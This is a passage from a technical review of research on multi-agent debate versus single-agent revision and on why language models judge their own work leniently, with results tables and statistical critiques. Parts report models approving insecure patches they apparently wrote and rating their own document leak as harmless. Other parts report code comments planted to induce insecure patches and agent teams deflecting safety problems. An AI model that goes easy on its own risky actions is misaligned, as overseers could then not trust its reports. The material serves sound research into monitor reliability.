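| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate did worse than revising alone in all six comparisons, even though it used two to three and a half times as many tokens. In the first row, Qwen improved just as much without any discussion as with debate, and slightly more after reading solutions to other problems. Without these controls, discussion would have seemed to more than double the accuracy of a single answer. The first prompt asked for at most four lines of working, so the first answers probably understate what the model can do.

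The 2.2-point gap on GSM-Hard with Qwen is more reliable than the 6-point gap on MMLU-Hard. The GSM-Hard gap comes from 1,017 problems, and revising alone scored higher than debate in every run. The MMLU-Hard gap comes from 100 questions, and most of it is from one run, where debate scored 54% and revising alone scored 68%. In another run, debate was ahead by a point. Debate was also slightly ahead when Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the test with more varied sampling (61.7% against 60.0%).

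Some of the reported p-values also look too small. With Llama on GSM-Hard, revising alone won on about 20 problems and debate on 15. These counts give a *p* of about 0.5, but the paper lists 0.155.

The debaters also had little to discuss, because the program cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before passing it on. This makes the experiment a good test of swapping short notes between copies of a small model, as many simple debate systems do, but a weaker test of careful argument. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave a similar result on GSM-Hard, with 58.6% for debate and 63.0% for revising alone.

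### One long line of reasoning

Another way to spend the computation is to let one agent think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that this should usually win, because agents lose information when they pass messages. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in context, and *M* the messages that other agents write from *C*. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

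*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the question is who was mayor of the town where a film's director was born. One agent looks up the director and reports "Springfield", without the state. The next agent can't tell which Springfield it was. A single agent that still has the director's biography in context can check.

The inequality applies to agents that see only messages. A debater usually has the original question as well, so it has lost no information. The inequality also describes the best possible use of the information, but a real model may overlook something in its context that another agent would point out. Tran and Kiela predict that several agents may do better than one if a model uses a long or noisy context badly.

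They tested both predictions on questions that require combining several facts, from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the ones a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The five multi-agent designs were:

- a chain of agents that each solve one step of a plan
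- agents that solve separate subtasks in parallel
- agents with different roles, such as solver and skeptic
- a debate between two agents, with a third agent giving the final answer
- several separate answers, from which a judge picks the best

These are the average accuracies over all models and both benchmarks, in percent.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
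| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |

A limit of 100 tokens was too low for any system to reason usefully. Above that, the single agent scored higher on average, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a point when the limit was high. The single agent also tended to use less of its limit. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 250 thinking tokens alone and 500 in a chain.

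Tran and Kiela tested the exception only on Qwen3-30B and only with the chain of agents, so the test doesn't directly concern debate. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the context with random words, but the chain did better at 70%. Masking the words gave a similar reversal. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a related topic, which is closer to the noise in an ordinary long conversation, the single agent stayed ahead.

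### Which questions debate rescues and which it spoils

An average difference near zero can mean that debate changes nothing, or that it corrects some answers and makes others wrong. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares, question by question, a vote over three answers with a debate in which two agents answer and criticize each other before a moderator decides. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens per question.

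On 300 MuSiQue questions with Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 43.7% and the vote 40.3%. Debate got 47 questions right that the vote got wrong, and got 37 wrong that the vote got right. With Ministral 3 8B, those counts were 27 and 33. Both methods had the same limit on computation, but a typical debate generated over 400 tokens, while a vote needed 26 with one model and 117 with the other.

Hu and colleagues then sorted the questions by how far the three voters had agreed. These are the results for Llama.

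| The three answers | Questions | Vote right | Rescued by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Debate helped when all three answers differed, leaving no majority for a vote to pick. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe. But debate seemed safe partly because the vote was right on only 12 of those questions, so debate had few right answers to change to wrong ones. It doesn't look safe with Ministral, where it changed 9 of about 18 right answers to wrong ones.

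Always choosing the right method for each question, whether a single answer, a vote or a debate, would have scored 14 points higher than using the best one throughout. A rule based on disagreement would miss most of that gain, because 31 of the 47 rescues came when at least two of the three answers agreed. Holding a debate only when all three answers differed raised the score by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, both well within the margin of error.

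Asking Llama to doubt its answers didn't separate the wrong ones from the right ones. For the 127 questions with unanimous answers, Hu and colleagues asked it for one reason its answer might be wrong, then let it keep or change the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. They acknowledge that the prompt's wording may have pushed it toward changing.

With Llama on GSM8K, debate scored 60.7% and the vote scored 83.3%. The token limit left each debater only 64 to 192 tokens per turn, which isn't much for working through arithmetic. An equal budget can make the comparison unfair to debate when it forces the agents to write in fragments.

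### How discussion does harm

Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even while it makes the individual agents more accurate. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test of Llama on GSM-Hard, the average agent was right 36.9% of the time after a debate and 32.2% after revising alone. Voting raised accuracy to 39.3% for the debaters and 41.0% for the agents that had revised alone. The debaters' answers had become more alike, so voting could correct fewer of their mistakes. The same reversal happened with Qwen on GSM-Hard and with Llama on MMLU-Hard.

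Agents also abandon right answers. In 100 cases, Ministral solved a GSM-Hard problem by revising alone but failed in a debate. In 96 of them, at least one agent had the right answer before the debate, and in 56, most agents did.

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity for much of the damage and report that agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. That figure seems to include agents that already agreed with the majority. Even agents that read solutions to unrelated multiple-choice questions were counted as adopting the majority's letter about 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance with four options. Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard provide better evidence of conformity: they agreed with one another more after debating than after revising alone (90% against 82%) and were right less often.

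In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), agents that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Teams of agents worked on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either, discussing one character at a time to work out who was who. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right over 97% of the time. Among those that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30%. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 4% of cases.

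Seeing a group's discussion can discourage agents from objecting to its answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, showed Llama 3 agents a group's final answer and asked whether they wanted to change it. When the agents also saw the discussion, they objected about 10% less often overall, and 60% less often on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. When agents did object, their replacement answers were no better on average.

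Kaesberg and colleagues got better results on StrategyQA by limiting the discussion. Scores rose 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own answer before reading anyone else's, and 7.4 points when agents could see only the solutions from the previous round and couldn't otherwise communicate. More agents also helped, while more rounds tended to hurt. None of these comparisons used equal computation, but the results fit the idea that groups lose accuracy when their answers become too similar too soon.

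The same paper is best known for finding that voting beats consensus by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. Much of that gap comes from a set of murder mysteries on which the 8B model failed to follow the consensus prompt. The gap disappears with the 70B model, and discussion with that model seldom beat a single agent reasoning step by step.

Teams can also miss problems because each agent leaves them to the others. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders to emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that it explained much of why agent teams acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems they came across. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats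 and mutual critique didn't reliably help. These teams were cooperating on a task instead of debating an answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that more agents means more checking.

### More roles or a larger model

If free discussion weakens a group, a stricter division of roles might avoid the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this on 300 factual claims, each with a fixed set of evidence passages. In their system, called a Tribunal, two agents separately propose quotations for or against the claim, and ordinary code checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. Finally, code derives a verdict or abstains.

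They compared the Tribunal with a single judge, a vote and a larger model.

| Method | Right, out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model, one verdict | 186 | 3,754 |
| 9B model, vote over five verdicts | 196 | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B model, with the Tribunal overruling it when it reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |
| 27B model, one verdict | 156 | 3,824 |
| 27B Tribunal | 156 | 16,709 |

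With a similar amount of computation, the Tribunal gained as much as the vote when used as a second stage, but did worse than a single verdict when used on its own. It did worse mainly because it abstained on 132 claims. One of these was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single judges rejected the claim. Every version of the Tribunal abstained. The 27B version did so because a rule required the claim to state a time period.

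The 27B model did worse than the 9B model because it more often answered that there wasn't enough information. When it did decide, it was right slightly more often (81%, against 75% for the 9B model). Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompts on the 9B model and switched off reasoning for all models, so this is weak evidence against larger models in general. Size has mattered more on other tasks. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in the study that measured running time, no arrangement of 8B agents matched a single answer from a 70B model.

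Changing the Tribunal's proposers made little difference, but changing its auditor altered the result on about a fifth of the claims. The Tribunal therefore behaved much like a second judge with the auditor's tendencies. Its main advantage over a vote may be that it provides a list of quotations for a person to check, though Pavlíček and colleagues didn't assess whether those quotations justified the verdicts.

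### Where discussion did win

The case for discussion is strongest when no agent has all the facts. *PACE* tested this on 200 problems where the information is split between agents, and debate beat a vote by 7.3 points. That figure is an upper bound because the vote had a smaller budget. A stricter estimate is 3.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. The argument for discussion here is stronger than the measured results, since agents that each know one piece of a puzzle can't combine the pieces by voting. But if a developer can put all the facts in one context, several agents may be unnecessary.

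Weaker evidence suggests that discussion helps when the first answers show no clear majority. This pattern appears in the three-way splits in Hu's data, and Wu and colleagues found that teams without an initial majority ended up about 8 points more accurate than otherwise similar teams. The researchers found both patterns by sorting their results, and neither study assigned teams to agree or disagree.

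Wu and colleagues also report the largest gains from debate. The share of teams with a completely correct solution rose from 17% to 69% on four-character puzzles and from 3% to 36% on eight-character puzzles. But these gains are measured against the teams' own first answers. The teams debated the characters one by one, arguing and revising their answers for each, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 could break ties. The GSM-Hard results show how much of such a gain can come from working on the problem again.

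Within those debates, the accuracy of the first answers was the best predictor of success, and larger teams also did better. A second pass through the characters, a different order of discussion and visible confidence scores made no significant difference. Mixing different models helped a little if some of them were strong, but the best member's ability largely limited how well the team did.

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which may be too weak to judge an argument. Debate had one of its better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model and the strongest in the equal-budget tests. On MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit of 500 thinking tokens or more. Tran and Kiela count such a gap as a tie whenever the 95% intervals overlap, which can hide a real difference.

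Part of that lead came from the single agent stopping early. When Tran and Kiela told it to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, debate's lead fell to between 0 and 3 points. Debate had no consistent lead with the same model on FRAMES, and the study didn't include a majority vote. Wu's puzzle results suggest that stronger models are better at abandoning a majority answer that is wrong, so results from 8B models may underestimate how much discussion helps current reasoning models.

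## Why models go easy on work in their own conversation

Agents in a discussion often give up right answers too easily, whereas the usual problem in self-review is that a model lets a mistake pass that it would have caught in another conversation. A fresh context helps, but it changes several things at once. With the working-day function, a reviewer in a new session no longer has the earlier plan or the user's "looks good", and nothing in the context implies that the reviewer wrote the function. The function also appears in a user turn instead of an assistant turn. If the change of turn is what helps, a developer may be able to paste the function into a new message of the same conversation instead of starting a new session, but this won't work if the history is causing the problem.

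### The same error in a different turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. In Tsui's example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the assistant turn already contains "The answer is 3". The model continues from there and ends its turn without comment. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model replies in a new turn and corrects the sum.

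A model that corrects the user's error evidently knows enough to correct its own. Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user turn),

where accuracy is how often the model ends up with the right answer. On 286 trivial questions, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 13.6% of the errors in its own turn and 79.7% of those in the user's. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.136/0.797 = 0.829. A value of 0 would mean that the turn makes no difference.

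The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. The tests included trivial questions, grade-school math problems with planted errors, and harder problems with real errors from other models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41%.

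Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the grade-school problems, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% the models reached when the error came from the user. So most of these models could find the error, but they didn't check for it without the added word.

Tsui traces this to training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "hmm" that signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. A little of that reduction is an artifact, because the model also got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three tests, which lowers the ratio used to measure the blind spot. But on the grade-school problems, its accuracy after an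 error in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

The turn an error appears in also affects the model's internal activations. Tsui computed the average difference in Llama's activations between the two versions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own turn. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, still far below the 65.2% for errors in the user's turn. A random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

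These results don't transfer directly to self-review, because nobody in the experiment asks the model to check anything. A model normally stops after a complete answer in an assistant turn, but when a wrong answer is in a user's message, the model has to reply, and the error is the obvious thing to write about. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship.

### Errors the models made themselves

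Tsui also tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on mistakes they had made themselves. When these mistakes appeared in a user turn, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

This figure doesn't conflict with the 64.5%, because the two measure different things. The blind spot compares the same error in two positions, so errors the model can't correct in either position don't contribute to it. Planted errors are often in problems the model can solve, whereas its own mistakes often come from not knowing how to solve the problem, and moving a mistake to another turn doesn't supply that knowledge.

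The formula doesn't work for natural mistakes either. The sample contains only mistakes that the model left uncorrected, so its accuracy in its own turn is zero by definition. The formula would give a blind spot of 100% even if the model corrected only one mistake in a thousand in the new position.

If a model makes 100 mistakes and would correct 10 of them in a user's message, presenting all 100 that way still leaves 90 uncorrected. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the mistakes that the models knew enough to catch, and they might well catch more if explicitly asked for a review. Some of the corrections may also come from the model simply solving the problem again.

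The smaller figure is more useful for deciding whether to open a new session, at least for small models. Song cites the 64.5% to support fresh-context review but didn't measure whether a new session removes the blind spot.

### Moving the error without removing the history

A developer can also keep the conversation and change only how the error appears in it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's written reasoning and then asked the agent to audit that reasoning. In the other conditions, they kept the earlier conversation and made the same request, but repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a system message labeled as memory.

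Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the agent explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new positions significantly raised the correction rate, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on math rose from 53% to 93%. Each combination had only about 30 tasks. The gains would also be smaller on an ordinary sample, because the researchers had selected tasks where the agent didn't correct the claim unprompted.

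Repeating a claim also points the agent to it, which accounts for part of the gain. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B on math.

| How the wrong claim appears | Explicitly corrected (%) |
|---|---|
| Only in the agent's own reasoning | 16.7 |
| Repeated in plain brackets | 33.3 |
| Repeated between neutral tags | 40.0 |
| Repeated in a system message labeled as memory | 70.0 |

Marking the claim off from the surrounding text accounts for up to 23 points of the gain, and the role adds another 30. In a separate control, repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning added only 7 points, which could be due to chance.

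General warnings didn't help. When Chen and colleagues told the agent that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3.3%. The agent usually recalculated the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. They think this happens because models have learned to respond to claims in messages from others but have little practice treating a piece of their own reasoning as something they can reject. They call the missing property addressability.

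The agents' final answers were about equally accurate in every position, because the agents had often fixed the error without mentioning it. The effect therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer, but it matters a great deal in a review, which is meant to list the errors. However, the experimenters already knew which claim to repeat, whereas a reviewer has to find it.

### Rating a patch after writing it

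Asking for a rating avoids some of these problems, because the request identifies the work and the model has to give a verdict. Khullar and colleagues collected ratings from ten models on four coding and tool-use datasets. In the first, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated the patches for correctness. In the second, comments hidden in the code led the models to write insecure patches, which they then rated for risk. The third had 200 prepared computer-use situations, many involving scam emails. In the fourth, an agent with access to company email could leak confidential documents.

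The correctness test has the clearest outcome, because the software's own tests show which patches work. AUROC fell from 0.99 in a new context to 0.92 a turn later and 0.89 in the same response, so the model would rank a broken patch above a working one about 1% of the time in the first case and 11% in the last. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken patches. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging code without running it, so these patches were probably easy to tell apart, and the drop could be larger or smaller on harder ones.

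This leniency sometimes had severe consequences for safety. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation implied that they had written it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context and at 0 after taking the action itself. Large swings toward harsher judgments also occurred but were five to ten times rarer.

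The position of the work can't fully explain the bias. Khullar and colleagues also put patches from other models in the assistant turn, where they looked like the rater's own, and the later-turn AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest on-policy, when the model had written the patch itself. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples that the monitor didn't write could therefore miss the problem.

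Changing the amount of hidden reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 could use before rating code had no consistent effect on the bias. The bias also appeared when the reasoning behind the patch was no longer in the context, so a model doesn't need to reread its own justification to be lenient.

The off-policy results are less consistent. In the computer-use situations, which the models hadn't generated, they still underestimated the risk when the action appeared to be their own. But when they rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten models were on average harsher in the format that implied they had written them.

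Khullar and colleagues caution that their prompts and datasets are simple. They didn't study agent sessions with many turns, or sessions in which software summarizes earlier turns to save space. They also had few cases of models taking seriously harmful actions without a setup designed to provoke such actions. In some tests, the models may have worked out that the action wasn't theirs.

### Being told who wrote it

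Khullar and colleagues found that a model's ratings of insecure patches depended much more on whether the patch was in the model's own earlier turn than on the author named in the prompt. In a new context, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt named the rater, another model or nobody as the author. This suggests that knowledge of authorship isn't the main cause of the leniency.

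Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They tested ten models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that source labels alone shifted ratings. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the models then rated these selections on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no text, so style couldn't reveal which one had made a selection. Ratings were 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when the prompt called a selection the model's own than when it attributed the selection to another language model. It made no difference whether the label was true.

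The two results are closer than they seem. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a 10-point range. Chae and colleagues had enough ratings to show that a small effect is real, while Khullar and colleagues compared their small effect with a much larger one.

The "other" label changed ratings more than the "own" label did. Compared with ratings without any label, the "other" label lowered scores by an average of 0.28 points, while the "own" label raised them by 0.15. GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of work labeled "other", and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings of work labeled "own". So telling a model that another model wrote the work may make its review stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

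When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores. They haven't tested tasks with checkable answers, which would be needed to show whether a label causes mistakes.

### When the user disagrees

In the cases so far, nobody has disputed the model's work. When someone does, being part of the conversation can make the model too quick to give in, rather than too lenient on its own work. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a different one from another model, along with that model's reasoning. In one condition, the user presented the other answer as a follow-up and asked the model to reconsider. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers in a single message and chose the better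 one.

The models' own answers were right about half the time. When they were wrong, the other answer was always right. The table shows how often the models chose the other answer, as a percentage averaged over all eight.

| | Follow-up from the user | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 56 | 44 |
| Model's own answer was right | 45 | 31 |
| Model's own answer was wrong | 66 | 56 |

Seven of the eight models accepted the same argument more often as a follow-up than side by side. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it 86% of the time as a follow-up and 57% of the time side by side. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, accepting it 38% of the time as a follow-up and 46% of the time side by side.

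The follow-up made models change more of both their right and wrong answers, so it had little effect on accuracy. Kim and Khashabi subtract the share of right answers that models abandoned from the share of wrong answers that they corrected, which gives 21.1 points for the follow-up and 24.6 for the side-by-side format. A model that starts out right half the time would end up right about 61% of the time with the follow-up and 62% with the side-by-side format.

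Confidence persuaded the models more than reasons did. A user who wrote only "The answer should be C" persuaded them 84.5% of the time, although the net correction was only 17.1 points. The same claim persuaded them 24.1% of the time in a more formal message that also gave only the answer.

The comparison changes more than the user's role; for example, the opposing argument always comes last in the follow-up. The questions were also all multiple choice, and weaker models tended to face arguments from stronger ones. Still, the result is a good reason to keep a judge out of the exchange it has to judge. A judge that hears an objection after giving its verdict is in the follow-up condition, and so is an agent in a peer debate when it reads the others' answers.

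A model that receives a reviewer's findings about its own code is in the same position, and it may change correct code because of a false positive. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. For code, that could mean giving a third session the program and the disputed finding without telling it which side is the user's.

### A preference that survives a new session

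A model may also favor its own work because of qualities such as the work's style or the model's typical way of solving a problem. This is self-preference, and a new session doesn't remove it, because the reviewer still has the same weights. Self-preference is a difference in how the model rates works by different authors in the same place, whereas self-attribution bias is a change in its rating of the same work when that work appears somewhere else.

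Self-preference is easy to overestimate, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. If researchers look only at cases where the model's answer was worse, they select questions that are hard for the model, so it may be guessing as a judge too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

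On multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one 62% of the time. It also chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, which leaves 19 points of self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, and almost none of that was self-preference. Across all tests, this comparison with other models' wrong answers removed about 90% of the apparent bias. The rest was concentrated in certain tasks and tended to be larger in larger models. Chae and colleagues also found no general self-preference in unlabeled ratings after they controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that used just two adjacent scores for more than four-fifths of their ratings.

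The remaining bias may depend partly on whether models recognize their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models favored their own outputs more when they correctly identified them, and the familiarity of the text didn't account for the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms. But self-preference returned when they removed more of the differences in style, so models must also respond to something other than wording.

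A model's recognition of its own text is hard to separate from its judgment of quality. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to say they wrote whichever text they consider better. After the researchers trained models to recognize their own text, the models also preferred it more often. This is some evidence that recognition can cause self-preference, though the training may also have taught the models to pick their own text regardless of the question.

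### Which explanation fits

Tsui's training-data explanation has the best causal evidence, because fine-tuning on corrections changed the behavior. It accounts well for models that don't stop to look for errors, but less well for lenient ratings. Reasoning models have seen many corrections in training and have almost no blind spot, yet Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in them too. An explicit request for a rating should also prompt a model to look for errors, much as "Wait" does.

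Addressability also explains only some of the results. It explains why an agent fails to name the wrong step when it has to search its own reasoning, but not why a model is lenient when asked to rate a particular patch, since the request already identifies what to judge. The two kinds of experiment probably measure different failures. That would also explain why planted errors were enough to produce a large effect in the experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues, while the ratings changed most when the model had produced the work itself.

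Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing the work commits a model to it and biases its later judgment, as people defend decisions they have already made. Unlike a person, though, a model that rates its patch a turn later has no memory of writing it and has only the text. It can't be defending its own decision unless something in that text identifies the decision as its own.

St. Amand and colleagues found that models were worse at recognizing their own text in assistant turns than in user turns, so recognition may not explain the leniency. When a single text appeared in an assistant turn, models' accuracy at distinguishing their own work from an equally strong model's was within about 5 points of chance. Models might still respond to familiar text without being able to identify it as their own. But familiarity alone doesn't explain the bias, because the patch is just as familiar in a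 new context, where models rated it accurately. The bias seems to occur only when the text is both familiar and in an assistant turn.

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, explains why models give in to objections, but it doesn't explain the blind spot. A sycophantic model would leave the user's errors alone, whereas these models corrected the user's errors far more often than their own. Chen and colleagues found that agents adopted a wrong claim from a user, tool or memory message at most 3.3% of the time, but adopted one from their own reasoning 83% of the time in a test with Qwen2.5-72B. A single instruction to treat the memory as true raised the first figure to 70%. Moving work out of the assistant turn therefore offers little protection if the prompt also includes an instruction to trust it.

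How a long history affects this bias is still mostly a guess. Khullar and colleagues found the bias after a single exchange, so a model can be lenient without hours of accumulated plans and approvals. A long history could make the bias worse, or it could weaken it by putting more text between the work and the review. Testing this would require long real sessions and three reviews of the same work: one in the original turn, one with the work pasted into a new user message, and one in a new session.

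## What the reviewer needs to see

A new session removes whatever makes a model lenient toward its own work, but it also removes everything the user said. Suppose the user who asked for the working-day function later mentioned that the payroll system subtracts public holidays separately. A reviewer that gets only the code may well report the missing holidays as an error, and if a developer acts on that report, the holidays will be subtracted twice. It may also miss the real bug, because only the user's request shows that the last day should count.

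The best argument against isolating a reviewer is that the history of a piece of work contains requirements, constraints and evidence the reviewer needs. Without them, a reviewer raises false alarms and fails to notice when work runs correctly but serves the wrong purpose, as most of Aletheia's technically correct Erdős solutions did. A reviewer given the full history can ignore whatever it doesn't need, instead of having to work without information it can't recover. Tran and Kiela make the same argument for using a single agent.

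The argument assumes that models really do ignore what they don't need, and the experiments on self-review suggest that they often don't. But a developer doesn't have to choose between the whole history and none of it. The context of a piece of work has four parts, and a developer can supply or withhold each one:

- the task and its rules, including later corrections and standing policies
- surrounding material, such as the code that calls the function
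- the record of actions and tool results, such as the tests the author ran and what they returned
- the author's reasoning, including its plan and its claims about the finished work

Researchers have tested the first three separately. The evidence on the fourth is less direct.

### The task and its rules

People rarely state every rule that applies to a request. A customer asking for a refund won't mention that the agent has to get confirmation first, because that rule is in the company's policy. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a checker lacks such rules. In its system, before any attempt at a task exists, a coding agent writes a program to check the attempts. The coding agent gets a list of the evidence the program will be able to read, a searchable library of 19,603 rules, and nine principles for writing fair checks, such as accepting a correct result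 whatever form it takes.

The table shows how well the checkers agreed with the official verdicts on 58 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and banking customers. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Aids available | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.787 |
| No evidence list | 0.726 |
| No rules | 0.472 |
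| No writing principles | 0.250 |
| None of the three | 0.563 |

If half of the attempts pass and the checker also passes half, a kappa of 0.787 means agreement on about 89% of attempts, and 0.472 means about 74%. So removing the rules reduced agreement a lot. In one case, a checker written without the library rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With all three aids, the same coding agent found a rule that ties the baggage allowance to membership, and its new checker accepted the booking.

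The last two rows show that rules can also do harm. With the rules and the evidence list but no writing principles, the coding agent wrote more checks, rejected more correct attempts, and did worse than with no aids. Even the full system was often too strict. Its checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The three aids also did not help every coding agent, and they lowered Claude Code's agreement on τ²-bench from 0.726 to 0.688.

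The rules also fit this test unusually well. The airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark, and the banking rules were the titles of its policy documents. Companies have policies too, but they seldom have a list that matches so closely what the examiner will check.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, removing the library changed nothing. The system uses its library only when the checker can read the agent's messages and actions, which it couldn't on this benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether code review needs rules. The small test by Asada and colleagues, where the relevant rule made a large difference, is better evidence for code. There is less support for adding the original request, and Song's fresh reviewer scored somewhat lower with it.

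### Surrounding code

Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, tested the effect of surrounding code on reviews of 1,438 real changes to Go programs. Each change was at most 20 lines long and had a comment from a human reviewer. DeepSeek-V3 listed every issue it could find, and a second model revised the code in response to each one. A review succeeded if at least one revision exactly matched the developers' own. The human reviewers' comments passed this test 36.1% of the time, so that is roughly the ceiling.

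| Code supplied with the change | Lines added | Comments per change | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.8 |
| Random code from files in the same commit | 149 | 3.9 | 23.0 |
| The enclosing function | 67 | 3.7 | 23.6 |
| Definitions and uses of the names in the change | 81 | 3.7 | 23.7 |
| Similar code from files in the same commit | 83 | 3.9 | 24.0 |
| Enclosing function and similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.6 |
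| All three types | 216 | 4.3 | 24.9 |

One change added a helper that deleted a test build through an outdated version of an interface. When the model saw no surrounding code, it suggested checking that the build existed before deleting it. When it saw a similar function that used the newer version, taken from another file, it raised the same point as the human reviewer.

The choice of code matters, because the best pair added as many lines as the random code but gained three times as much. Some of the gain may come from longer lists of comments, since each extra comment is another chance to match the human revision and the score doesn't penalize false alarms. Some of the random code was probably relevant too, since it came from the same commit.

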